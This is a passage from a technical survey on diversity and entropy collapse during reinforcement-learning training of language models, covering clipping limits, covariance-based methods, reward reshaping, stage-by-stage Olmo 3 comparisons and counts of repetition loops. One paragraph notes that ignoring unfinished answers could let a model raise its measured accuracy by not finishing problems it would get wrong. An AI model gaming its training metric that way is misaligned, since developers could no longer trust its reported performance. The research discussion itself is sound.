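Both limits are usually 0.2. The training signal for a token with a positive advantage stops once the token's probability has risen by 20%, and the signal for one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Every ρ is 1 at the first update on a batch, so clipping matters only when the algorithm makes several updates on the same batch.

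The upper limit restrains rare tokens much more than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, compares a token at 1% probability with one at 90%. The first reaches its limit at 1.2%, but the second would reach its limit at 108%, so the limit never restrains it. The lower limit, by contrast, protects rare tokens in wrong answers by stopping training from pushing them further down.

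Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* by assigning rewards at random. Random rewards favour no answer, so on average they shouldn't change entropy. But with both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Weakening the upper limit raised entropy, and weakening the lower limit reduced it. Park and colleagues prove that the limits have these effects, with high probability, when one token dominates at each position. That condition fits language models well. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps.

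They also tested the limits under realistic conditions. They copied a Qwen model and its optimizer state after one update, then gave every copy the same second update, changing only the clipping rule. The lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0006 nats, and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015 nats. This is good causal evidence, but it covers only a single update.

To see whether this matters for problem solving, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on real mathematics rewards with three random seeds per setting. Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy hardly changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Removing the lower limit instead reduced pass@32 to 50.2% and average accuracy to 35.6%. The upper limit evidently kept the model from finding some answers it could otherwise reach in many attempts, but it had little effect on a typical attempt.

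### Raising the upper limit

Most developers raise the upper limit instead of removing it. *DAPO* calls this Clip-Higher and uses it because, in early runs, the answers in some groups had become nearly identical. The limit of 0.28 that *DAPO* recommends lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise somewhat faster. If a token started at a probability of 1% and rose by the maximum amount in every batch, it would reach 50% after 22 batches with a limit of 0.2 and after 16 with a limit of 0.28. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a recipe for prolonged training, adopts the same change and reports that it helps retain entropy and reduces premature mode collapse.

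The best limit varies between set-ups. In tests by He and colleagues, limits of 0.25 and 0.265 slowed the fall in entropy and improved test scores, but at 0.28 entropy rose sharply and the scores did not improve. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, tried several limits on Qwen3-8B-Base. The model's accuracy on the 30-question 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 32.3% with a limit of 0.20, 34.9% with 0.22 and 40.6% with 0.26.

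With the recommended settings, their model's entropy jumped during the first 80 steps, and accuracy later levelled off. The highest-entropy tokens at first included many words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 the model mostly used formulaic words such as "so" and "let". Reasoning can therefore become more uniform while entropy is high, much as Du and Tanaka-Ishii saw sentence templates repeat at a fixed entropy.

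### Restraining a few extreme tokens

Cui and colleagues proposed two methods based on the covariance rule. For every token i in a batch, they compute its contribution to the covariance between log-probability and advantage:

c(i) = (ln π(i) − average ln π) × (A(i) − average A).

Clip-Cov randomly selects 0.02% of all tokens, from those with a contribution between 1 and 5, and removes them from the update. KL-Cov adds a KL penalty on the tokens with the largest contributions, which make up 0.2% of all tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one. This penalty measures divergence from the recent policy that generated the answers, so it doesn't keep the model close to the original reference model.

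The formula suggests that the methods of Cui and colleagues mainly protect rare tokens in wrong answers, as the lower clipping limit does, although Cui and colleagues describe the danger as likely tokens with high advantages. If the average log-probability is −0.4 and the average advantage is zero, a token in a right answer with a probability near 1 and an advantage of 1 contributes only 0.4 to the covariance. A token in a wrong answer with a probability of 0.5% and an advantage of −1 contributes 4.9. Measurements by Yu and colleagues fit this reading. In their trained models, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 99% of the positive covariance in wrong answers but only 5% to 18% in right ones.

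Cui and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary GRPO and with a raised upper limit of 0.28. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 |
| Raised upper limit | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 |

On AIME 2024, simply raising the limit worked almost as well as KL-Cov. The scores differed by 1.2 points, which is less than half a question. KL-Cov had a clearer advantage on AIME 2025, and the raised limit lost seven points on MATH-500, a broader set of problems. Over all seven tests, KL-Cov beat GRPO by 6.4 points with the 32-billion-parameter model and by 2.0 points with the 7-billion-parameter one. It also kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level where GRPO's plateaued. With the raised limit, training gradually became unstable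 and scores declined.

These are accuracy figures, so they don't show whether the model kept more ways of solving a problem. Jin and colleagues ran the same methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and also reported pass@64. The coding column gives accuracy on a programming test, and the training did not cover programming.

| Method | Entropy (nats) | Accuracy | pass@64 | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
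| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 7.2% |
| Raised upper limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Random removal of tokens with positive advantages | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 8.8% |

Every method raised pass@64 in mathematics, but none raised accuracy. The random control did almost as well as Clip-Cov on accuracy but not on pass@64, where choosing tokens by covariance rather than at random added 2.7 points. The methods also removed a good part of the model's improvement in coding, where it had started at 3.6%. Perhaps greater certainty helps in programming because one wrong character can break a solution.

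Yu and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on distinct answers because they measured how much of the original variety in solution strategies each model retained. Their comparison includes full DAPO, which combines a raised upper limit with other changes, and EP-GRPO, which adjusts each token's advantage according to the model's uncertainty.

| Method | Strategies retained, 3B model | Strategies retained, 7B model | pass@64, 3B | pass@64, 7B |
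|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 100% | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 94.2% | 89.6% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 91.1% | 88.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 96.0% | 93.5% | 93.2% | not reported |
| KL-Cov | 94.8% | 92.3% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| EP-GRPO | 99.9% | 96.2% | 93.2% | 94.8% |

The two covariance methods retained slightly more strategies than GRPO at both sizes, while DAPO retained slightly fewer. Each result comes from one training run, so the gaps of a point or two may be noise. Still, the results show no sign that DAPO's raised limit, which was meant to protect exploration, preserves different solution methods.

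Clip-Cov also failed badly in this study. It was the method used in the 7-billion-parameter run whose accuracy fell to 0.2%, and the table shows that run before the failure. During the collapse, most batches contained no tokens for Clip-Cov to remove. However, Verma reports in *What Broke & Why* (2026) that Clip-Cov succeeded in training a search agent after other attempts had failed. Entropy settled into a slow decline from about 0.73 to 0.64 nats, and accuracy on simple searches improved.

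### Reweighting right and wrong answers

Jin and colleagues also tried controlling entropy through the sign of the advantage. Their rule multiplies the training signal of every token with a positive advantage by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight starts at zero, rises by 0.05 when entropy is above a target of 0.2 nats and falls by 0.05 when entropy is below it. The method reached an accuracy of 45.7% and a pass@64 of 73.2%, both slightly above GRPO, with entropy at 0.19 nats. Coding accuracy was again worse, at 6.9%.

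It is not obvious that the sign of the advantage should matter. If a policy gives two right answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one 0.2, training only on right answers, with an advantage of 1, changes the three logits on average by 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16 times the step size. Training only on the wrong answer, with an advantage of −1, changes them by the same amounts. The updates match because the probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the right answers as a group is the same operation as lowering the wrong one.

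In Jin and colleagues' experiments, however, training only on positive advantages and training only on negative ones left entropies that differed by a factor of about 60. Something in the practical algorithm must break the symmetry. Clipping is a good candidate, since the upper limit applies only to positive advantages and the lower limit only to negative ones. Another is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives positive updates more weight on hard problems and negative updates more weight on easy ones. If clipping is the main reason, methods that rely on the sign should have less effect when training uses one update per batch.

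Wu and colleagues change the signs of the advantages by replacing GRPO's baseline, the average reward, with a quantile. When rewards are 0 or 1 and K = 0.4, as in their setup, the baseline is 0 if at most 60% of the answers in a group are right and 1 otherwise. If two of eight answers are right, those two get an advantage of 2.31, up from 1.73 under GRPO, and the wrong ones get zero. If seven of eight are right, those seven get zero and the wrong one gets −3.02. The model learns from rare successes on hard problems and from the remaining failures on easy ones. About 80% of answers have no effect on the update.

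Wu and colleagues' proof that this rule prevents both collapse and explosion wrongly assumes that a different baseline changes each logit's expected update. Under the exact policy gradient, a fixed baseline cancels out, which is also why the two updates in the example above are identical. They did observe stable entropy, but it probably comes from clipping or from sampling effects that the proof leaves out. They report better accuracy across several models and a similar pass@16, so the rule seems to improve the typical answer without widening the range of problems the model can solve.

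### Steering entropy along a chosen curve

*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats entropy as a setting that developers can schedule, like the size of the training steps. Its method, Entrocraft, sets a target entropy range for each stage of training. Before each update, it discards answers with positive advantages if entropy is below the range, and answers with negative advantages if entropy is above it. Otherwise it keeps all the answers.

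In one trial, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on mathematics problems with several methods. Average accuracy on three tests was 47.2% with GRPO, 47.0% with an entropy bonus, 47.4% with a raised upper limit and 48.2% with Clip-Cov. Adding Entrocraft to GRPO raised the average to about 53%, and pass@32 from 74.0% to 78.2%. Adding it to GSPO, a variant of GRPO that works with whole sequences, raised the average less, from 47.4% to 49.8%. Much of the difference between the two Entrocraft averages comes from one test, the AMC, on which Entrocraft scored 65.0% with GRPO and 56.1% with GSPO.

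A fixed entropy target of 0.5 nats worked for the first 200,000 training samples, then entropy began to swing and accuracy dropped. By then most answers were correct, so very few were left to learn from whenever the method discarded the correct ones. A target range that fell linearly from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 nats gave the best results, and the model was still improving after 400,000 samples. This schedule still lets entropy fall most of the way, but later and more gradually than ordinary training would. In the same comparison, Clip-Cov's entropy exploded after 300,000 samples, and its MATH-500 score fell from 79.7% to 77.5%.

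### Keeping, changing or dropping the KL penalty

In theory, a KL penalty keeps equally good answers in the same proportions as in the reference model. But many recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty, mainly because it limits how far the model can improve.

He and colleagues tested this by training a model with a penalty of 0.001 in the first stage, then continuing from that model in the second stage with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the policy moved back towards the reference until the divergence was close to zero, and its AIME 2024 score hardly improved. They dropped the penalty from all their released models. Cui and colleagues found that a reference penalty kept entropy stable but made accuracy worse. In the creative-writing trial by Motwani and colleagues, the penalty also removed nearly all of the model's advantage over its original version.

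There are also practical reasons to drop the KL penalty. It requires a second model to score every token, which takes a lot of compute for long answers. A program that checks answers is also harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less need to keep the policy near ordinary text. *DAPO* has no KL penalty to counteract its raised limit. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy without the penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant output.

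Some methods change the penalty instead. KL-Cov applies it to a tiny share of tokens and measures it from a recent policy. ProRL (2025), a recipe for prolonged training, keeps a full penalty but occasionally replaces the reference with a newer copy of the policy. This avoids the pull back to the starting point that He and colleagues saw, but it protects only the variety that the newer copy still has. A penalty also doesn't cancel the effect of clipping. When Park and colleagues added one to their runs with random rewards, the clipping limits still pushed entropy in the same directions.

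### Changing the target

The methods described so far slow the loss of entropy but leave the reward unchanged. Other methods change the reward or the objective so that the optimal policy produces varied outputs.

The correction that GX-Chen and colleagues derived for uneven reference probabilities leads to a method called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It first sets a threshold above which answers count as good. Among the good answers in a batch, it takes the one that the reference model finds most likely, z, as an anchor. Every good answer y then receives the reward

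r(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].

With a KL penalty of strength β, the reference probability of y cancels, and all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. Small differences in score above the threshold then no longer matter, and neither does the reference model's preference. In effect, MARA turns the KL penalty into an entropy bonus that covers only good answers, so it doesn't reward nonsense as a plain entropy bonus does. But it still counts every wording as a separate answer, so it would favour a solution that can be phrased in many ways. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improves quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

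Gai and colleagues propose differential smoothing, which adds −γ ln π(y) to the reward of a right answer, where γ sets the strength, so rare right answers get a higher reward than common ones. For wrong answers, the method reverses the sign of this term. They report gains in both accuracy and pass@k on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, whereas a plain entropy bonus rarely improves both.

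Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by the answer's frequency. In a bandit with softmax probabilities, the logit of option i then changes at a rate of

π(i) [r(i)/π(i) − Σ r(k)] = r(i) − π(i) Σ r(k).

The rate is zero when π(i) = r(i)/Σ r(k), so each option ends up with probability proportional to its reward. In practice, the method estimates each answer's frequency from the group. Suppose a group of eight contains five copies of one right answer, one copy of another and two wrong answers. The common right answer has a frequency of 5/8 and a scaled reward of 1.6, while the rare one has a scaled reward of 8. The group average is 2, so the common answer has a negative advantage and loses probability even though it is right. This brings the two right answers closer to an even split.

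Sinha and colleagues tested inverse scaling on grids with several equally good regions, using the same network and an entropy bonus for every method. On a two-dimensional grid, the average error in the final distribution was 0.028 for GRPO and 0.003 with inverse scaling. FlowRL, which is designed to match the distribution of rewards, had the same error as GRPO and also settled on one region. On a four-dimensional grid, inverse scaling reduced the error by only 29%, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

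Under this formula, each answer's share of the probability is proportional to its reward, so small rewards for wrong answers add up. If ten wrong answers each earn 0.1 for correct formatting and the right answer earns 1.1, the right answer gets only 52% of the probability. The method also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. If it treats every different wording as a new answer, all eight answers in a group have a frequency of 1/8. The scaling then multiplies every reward by eight, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. If the method compares only the final numbers, it can't preserve different routes to the same solution.

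In distribution matching, developers specify the desired policy and then train the model towards it. Kruszewski and colleagues remove the wrong answers from the reference model's distribution and leave the proportions of the right ones unchanged. They approximate this target with a family of divergences that runs from reverse to forward KL, so a developer can trade accuracy for coverage. On a benchmark of formal theorem proving, their method solved more problems over many attempts than any method they compared it with. If the reference model preferred one of two right answers 9 to 1, that ratio would stay the same under their target but become even under MARA. Their target is the safer choice if the reference model's preferences carry useful information, and MARA is safer if they don't.

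### Repetition in these trials

Most of these trials measured token entropy, accuracy and pass@k, and the main comparisons did not count repetition loops. Jin and colleagues measured the share of distinct word sequences, which would fall if answers looped but also falls when different answers resemble one another. Yu and colleagues tracked answer length and the share of answers in the required format. Only Yeo and colleagues and Motwani and colleagues measured repeated text, and both tested changes to the reward. It is therefore unknown whether a method such as Clip-Cov makes loops rarer. Higher average entropy does not guarantee fewer loops, since the increase can come entirely from positions outside them.

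One experiment by He and colleagues comes close to addressing the question. At the start of training, about 40% of the answers from their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached the limit of roughly 8,000 tokens. Such answers normally count as wrong because they contain no final result. The researchers worried that this punished sound reasoning that had run out of space, so they tried excluding unfinished answers from the training updates.

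When He and colleagues left unfinished answers out of training, accuracy among finished answers rose, as they had hoped. But the share of unfinished answers also climbed steadily, and overall training accuracy fell. Under the normal rule, which counts unfinished answers as wrong, that share had dropped sharply. Later tests of the models with a 32,000-token limit showed no benefit from leaving out unfinished answers, and the team went back to counting them as wrong.

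They don't report whether the unfinished answers were repetitive. The result is still relevant to loops, because an answer that loops until the limit is also unfinished. Ignoring these answers in training removes the main penalty for looping, and a model could then raise its measured accuracy by not finishing problems it would otherwise get wrong.

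## Comparisons of diversity before and after each training stage

Developers usually train a base model, which has learned only to predict text, in several further stages before they release it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Training on preferences or on a reward comes later. If the finished model's outputs lack variety, the loss may have happened during reward training or before it. Measuring diversity after each stage can help to locate the loss, but in the best-known early case, outsiders did not know which stages the model had been through.

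### A favourite number and a wedding party

Much of the discussion of mode collapse in language models goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. It compared OpenAI's instruction-following model text-davinci-002 with davinci, an older base model. When asked "are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer, and it gave many of its tokens probabilities above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Changing the prompt changed the most likely number, often to 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from roughly 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% if all the numbers were equally likely.

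Conjecture also ran a simple test for attractors. It changed some words in the middle of the answer about bugs and let text-davinci-002 continue at a temperature of zero. After one edit, the model worked the new words into the argument and then ended with the same sentence as before. The conclusion changed only after several more edits. Conjecture found no such behaviour in the base model, davinci, even at low temperatures. However, it gave no counts, and sensible answers to the same question often end similarly anyway. The post also reports that text-davinci-002 tended to copy a summary from its prompt almost word for word, while davinci did not.

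Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, recalled that the company had accidentally trained another model too hard against a reward for positive sentiment. However a story began, the model ended up describing a wedding party. It usually found a plausible transition, but at least once it broke off the story and started a new one about a wedding. The theory of corners predicts this if the sentiment scorer gives weddings the highest score regardless of what comes before, because the same ending then earns the most reward for every prompt.

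Conjecture had blamed RLHF for all of this, but changed the post's title and added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on samples that people rated highly. The wedding model is still an example of collapse under reward training, but the evidence for it is an anecdote without published data.

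Training on highly rated samples resembles reward training. Suppose a model writes answers, people mark each one good or bad, and the model learns to imitate the good ones. On average, the first update points in the same direction as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. This equivalence fails if the samples come from a different model, but the selected samples are still the ones the raters liked.

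### The 2023 reply

The same company published a reply in 2023 arguing that RLHF does not cause more mode collapse than other fine-tuning. The reply compared text-davinci-002 with its actual base model, code-davinci-002, and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The RLHF model did not settle on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the other two.

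The reply also returned to a story in which a Google chatbot hires a lawyer. Conjecture had found it strange that text-davinci-002 kept ending this story with the narrator walking out. In ten attempts at a temperature of 0.3, the older davinci model ended it that way six times and fell into a repetition loop three times. Loops were more common in the base model than in the fine-tuned ones. Ten samples at a low temperature are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model can become both less varied between answers and less prone to loops.

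According to the reply, RLHF might be harmless because the KL penalty limits how far the policy's entropy can move from the reference model's. But this limit is loose when the policy collapses onto something that was already likely under the reference model.

Critics objected to measuring diversity by next-token entropy. It works for a random number, which takes one token, but a model can have many word choices at every step of a story and still end every story at a wedding. One critic who had written poetry with both models found text-davinci-003 much narrower than text-davinci-002. The researchers who replied agreed that the effect is hard to measure. They had tried comparing whole texts by their numerical representations, but the method gave large distances between similar texts. They also acknowledged that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed lower entropy after RLHF. Both sides relied on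 a few prompts and on models whose training data they could not see.

### Supervised tuning compared with RLHF

Kirk and colleagues avoided much of this guesswork by training their own models. They started from LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, and taught it to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 examples. They then trained it with PPO against a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. For a second task, instruction following, they used models that another team had trained in much the same way.

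"Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" measured diversity in three ways: the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length; the difference in meaning between texts; and how often sentences from different outputs contradicted rather than implied each other. RLHF models gave much less varied answers to the same input than supervised models did. Their answers to different inputs were also less varied on some measures, but the difference was smaller. However, RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles after training on Reddit posts.

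This is direct evidence that reward training can remove variety that survived supervised tuning. But the comparison starts from the supervised model, so it doesn't show how much variety had already been lost. The KL penalty could not restore any variety lost earlier, because its reference model was the supervised model.

Human preferences may be part of the cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour answers that a base model finds likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose this adds α ln π_ref(y) to the reward of every answer y. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal probabilities of equally good answers are then proportional to

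π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β).

If α equals β, two answers whose probabilities start at a ratio of 9 to 1 end at 81 to 1. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because the reward model would only learn the annotators' bias more precisely.

Other comparisons find the loss of diversity at different stages. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn et al., 2024) separated the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs. It found that supervised tuning and reward training affect the two differently, so the stage that appears responsible for the loss can depend on the measure. For reasoning models, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek et al., 2025) reports that pass@k deteriorates quickly during supervised tuning while single-attempt accuracy improves, and that reinforcement learning does not restore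 pass@k.

Supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce the diversity of a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares this diversity with that of the target data and finds that a model's outputs can be too varied or not varied enough. Fine-tuning can bring them closer to the target in either case. The choice of data to imitate may therefore matter more than the use of imitation as a training method.

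### Three lineages from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the diversity of outputs from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage. Each version had 7 billion parameters. The 15 tasks included arithmetic, programming, summaries, stories and questions about values. For most tasks, they used 500 prompts and drew 16 answers to each.

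The versions belong to three lineages:

- Think learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, then went through preference tuning and reward training.
- Instruct went through the same kinds of stages, but its supervised data came from a wider range of sources and left out the reasoning.
- RL-Zero skipped the first two stages. Its developers applied reward training directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or training lengths.

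The preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. In theory, DPO has the same target as reward training with a KL penalty, but it needs no separate reward model. The reward stage used a variant of GRPO with checkable rewards and no KL penalty.

The main measure was semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers to the same prompt. If 16 answers form two groups of eight, with identical answers within each group and a distance of 1 between the groups, the score is 0.53. If 15 answers are identical and one is at a distance of 1 from the rest, the score is 0.125. The table shows how much of the base model's score remained after each stage, averaged over all 15 tasks.

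| Lineage | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety in supervised tuning, and reward training later restored a little. For Instruct, DPO removed 37% of the variety remaining after supervised tuning. In RL-Zero, the median across tasks was 94%, and the lowest figure was 71%, for summaries of news articles.

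Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data affects where collapse happens, and that the training method alone does not explain it. Two teachers supply a narrow range of answers, so a model that imitates them closely also produces a narrow range, which leaves little diversity for preference and reward training to remove.

### A large loss from reward training

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, reward training had a much larger effect on the Instruct lineage.

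| Instruct lineage on GSM8K | Accuracy | Diversity of all answers | Diversity of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52% | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| After supervised tuning | 73% | 0.105 | 0.098 |
| After DPO | 77% | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| After reward training | 80% | 0.078 | 0.074 |

DPO raised diversity here, and reward training then removed nearly half of the model's diversity, an amount equal to 37% of the base model's score. The loss can't be explained simply by the model making fewer mistakes, because accuracy rose by only three points and correct answers lost almost as much diversity as answers overall. Reward training can evidently cause a large loss by itself if the model still has diversity to lose.

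On some tasks, diversity falls mainly because training removes mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that narrowing among right answers accounts for less than 10% of the lost diversity on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but for 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

The loss of diversity also reduces how much a user gains from asking several times. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, while Think, which started at 93%, gained only 0.4 points. Think's 16 answers were nearly identical, so they offered little independent evidence.

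### Why the stages are hard to compare

RL-Zero's high diversity score is weaker evidence for reward training than it looks, because most versions learned very little, and a model that has hardly changed will have kept most of its variety. These versions scored 50% to 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Judges rated their stories about equal to the base model's.

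One exception is an RL-Zero version trained for longer on code. Its success rate on HumanEval rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. The diversity of all its programs rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, but among correct programs it fell from 0.123 to 0.071. A measure of program structure changed much less, from 0.590 to 0.576. The base model solved few of these problems, so the two sets of correct programs cover different problems, which may explain part of the difference.

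The 71% minimum is an average over the six RL-Zero versions, and some lost more. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the version trained with general rewards kept only 49% of the base model's semantic diversity. A judge preferred its answers to the base model's 77% of the time, so its answers improved while becoming less diverse. But another measure, the effective number of distinct answers, fell only from 2.2 to 2.0. Two versions trained on code scored 0.178 and 0.314 on the same task, which suggests that single runs can differ widely.

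The order of training also complicates the comparison. Instruct's supervised stage started from Think's supervised model rather than the base model. Diversity had already fallen to 38% of its original level by then, and training on broader data raised it to 62%. The table doesn't show this 24-point increase, which is good evidence that supervised tuning can restore variety. Because Instruct was built on Think's supervised model, the two are not fully independent tests.

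Reward training may also have shaped the supervised data. DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and many of Instruct's examples came from OpenAI's chat models. In the instruction-following experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the supervised answers came from text-davinci-003, the RLHF model in the 2023 dispute. If reward training had made a teacher's outputs less varied, a student that imitated them would lose variety in its supervised stage. Comparing the student's stages would then make imitation look like the original cause of a loss that began with the teacher's reward training.

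A base model often does not treat a prompt as an instruction, so some of its variety is irrelevant text, and a fall in diversity after training can reflect better answers. Sampling settings matter less here. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, and the base model's semantic diversity was only 11% lower than at its recommended settings.

On the story task, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as varied wording around similar content. But the base model's low score may come from repetition within each story, because a text that loops contains few distinct word sequences. Low temperatures make loops more likely, and the base model's score rose to 0.36 at its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1. The training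 stages that made the stories more alike may therefore also have made each story less repetitive, but this is untested because Karouzos and colleagues did not count loops.

A cleaner experiment would train some copies of one base model with supervised learning and others with reward, using the same prompts. It would stop training when the copies reached the same accuracy, then compare the diversity of their correct answers. Other copies would go through both stages, some starting with supervised training and others with reward training. The supervised examples must come from people or base models, so that the copies don't inherit mode collapse from a teacher model.

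### Default answers and lost perspectives

A narrow model may still be able to give other answers if the prompt calls for them. Conjecture got a fairly even spread of random numbers from text-davinci-002 by having it imitate a Python interpreter, although this worked much less well in a chat. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends verbalized sampling to restore variety without further training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. This method can recover only answers that the model still produces when asked for a list, and the stated probabilities may not match how often the model would otherwise give each joke.

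Changing the format does not always increase diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning, diversity changed little on most tasks. They report that this recovered no diversity, but their figures show that diversity doubled for summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Those summaries were also much worse, beating the human-written references only 12.5% of the time instead of 38.2%.

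In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether prompting can recover a viewpoint that training has discouraged. They trained models to prefer one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions that had a reasonable answer for each side. On new questions, they measured default collapse, where the model almost always takes the trained side when the prompt doesn't ask for either, and steerability, the model's ability to take whichever side the prompt requests.

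Supervised tuning produced default collapse within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, and the collapse spread to topics left out of training. At first the models still followed instructions to take the other side, but this steerability declined as training continued. RLHF and DPO had both effects too, and steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker. In the RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues calculated the expected reward exactly from the two options instead of sampling answers, so the collapse came from a reward that favoured one answer, not from bad luck in sampling.

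When steering failed, the model usually couldn't identify which answer matched the requested view. Less often, it recognised the right answer but still gave the other one. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still defend it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training.

After supervised tuning, Llama-3.1 had almost no steerability left. Dierking and colleagues then trained it briefly to identify which answer expresses which view, without asking it to adopt either. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90%, while the model largely kept its trained default. A few updates are unlikely to have taught it these cultural differences, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights, even though prompts no longer elicited it. However, the recognition questions were worded similarly to the steering instructions, which may have helped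 the recovery. These models also learned from deliberately one-sided data, and a model trained on a mixture of values may lose less steerability.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent default collapse. The developer chooses a target share q(s) for each perspective s, and a penalty discourages the model from departing from it. If ordinary RLHF would give that perspective a share of p(s), the new optimum is proportional to

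p(s)^(1−α) q(s)^α,

where α runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the strength of the penalty. Suppose RLHF would favour one of two views by 99 to 1 and the target is an even split. The odds fall to about 10 to 1 at α = 0.5 and to 1.6 to 1 at α = 0.9. In two early tests, the method moved a model closer to the target on one cultural difference while a reward pushed it to one side on another. To save samples, the practical version pools answers to many prompts and compares the overall mix with the target. A model could therefore meet the target while giving the same answer to a given prompt every time, as long as its answers to different prompts balanced out.

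## Observations of loops in released models

The larger stage-by-stage comparisons measured how varied a model's answers are but did not count repetition loops. Since late 2025, several teams have counted them in released models, mostly reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They drew 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens, and counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

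All nine models looped under greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned to reason by imitating the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher looped in 4%. Three Qwen models that learned from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of answers at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. Hard problems also made loops more likely. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest third of the problems and 13% at the easiest third.

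QwQ-32B's looping rate is 4% under the strict definition, but would be 49% with a looser threshold of ten tokens repeated ten times. Pipis and colleagues read answers that only the looser threshold had caught and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a formula repeated for good reason.

### A hard step beside an easy one

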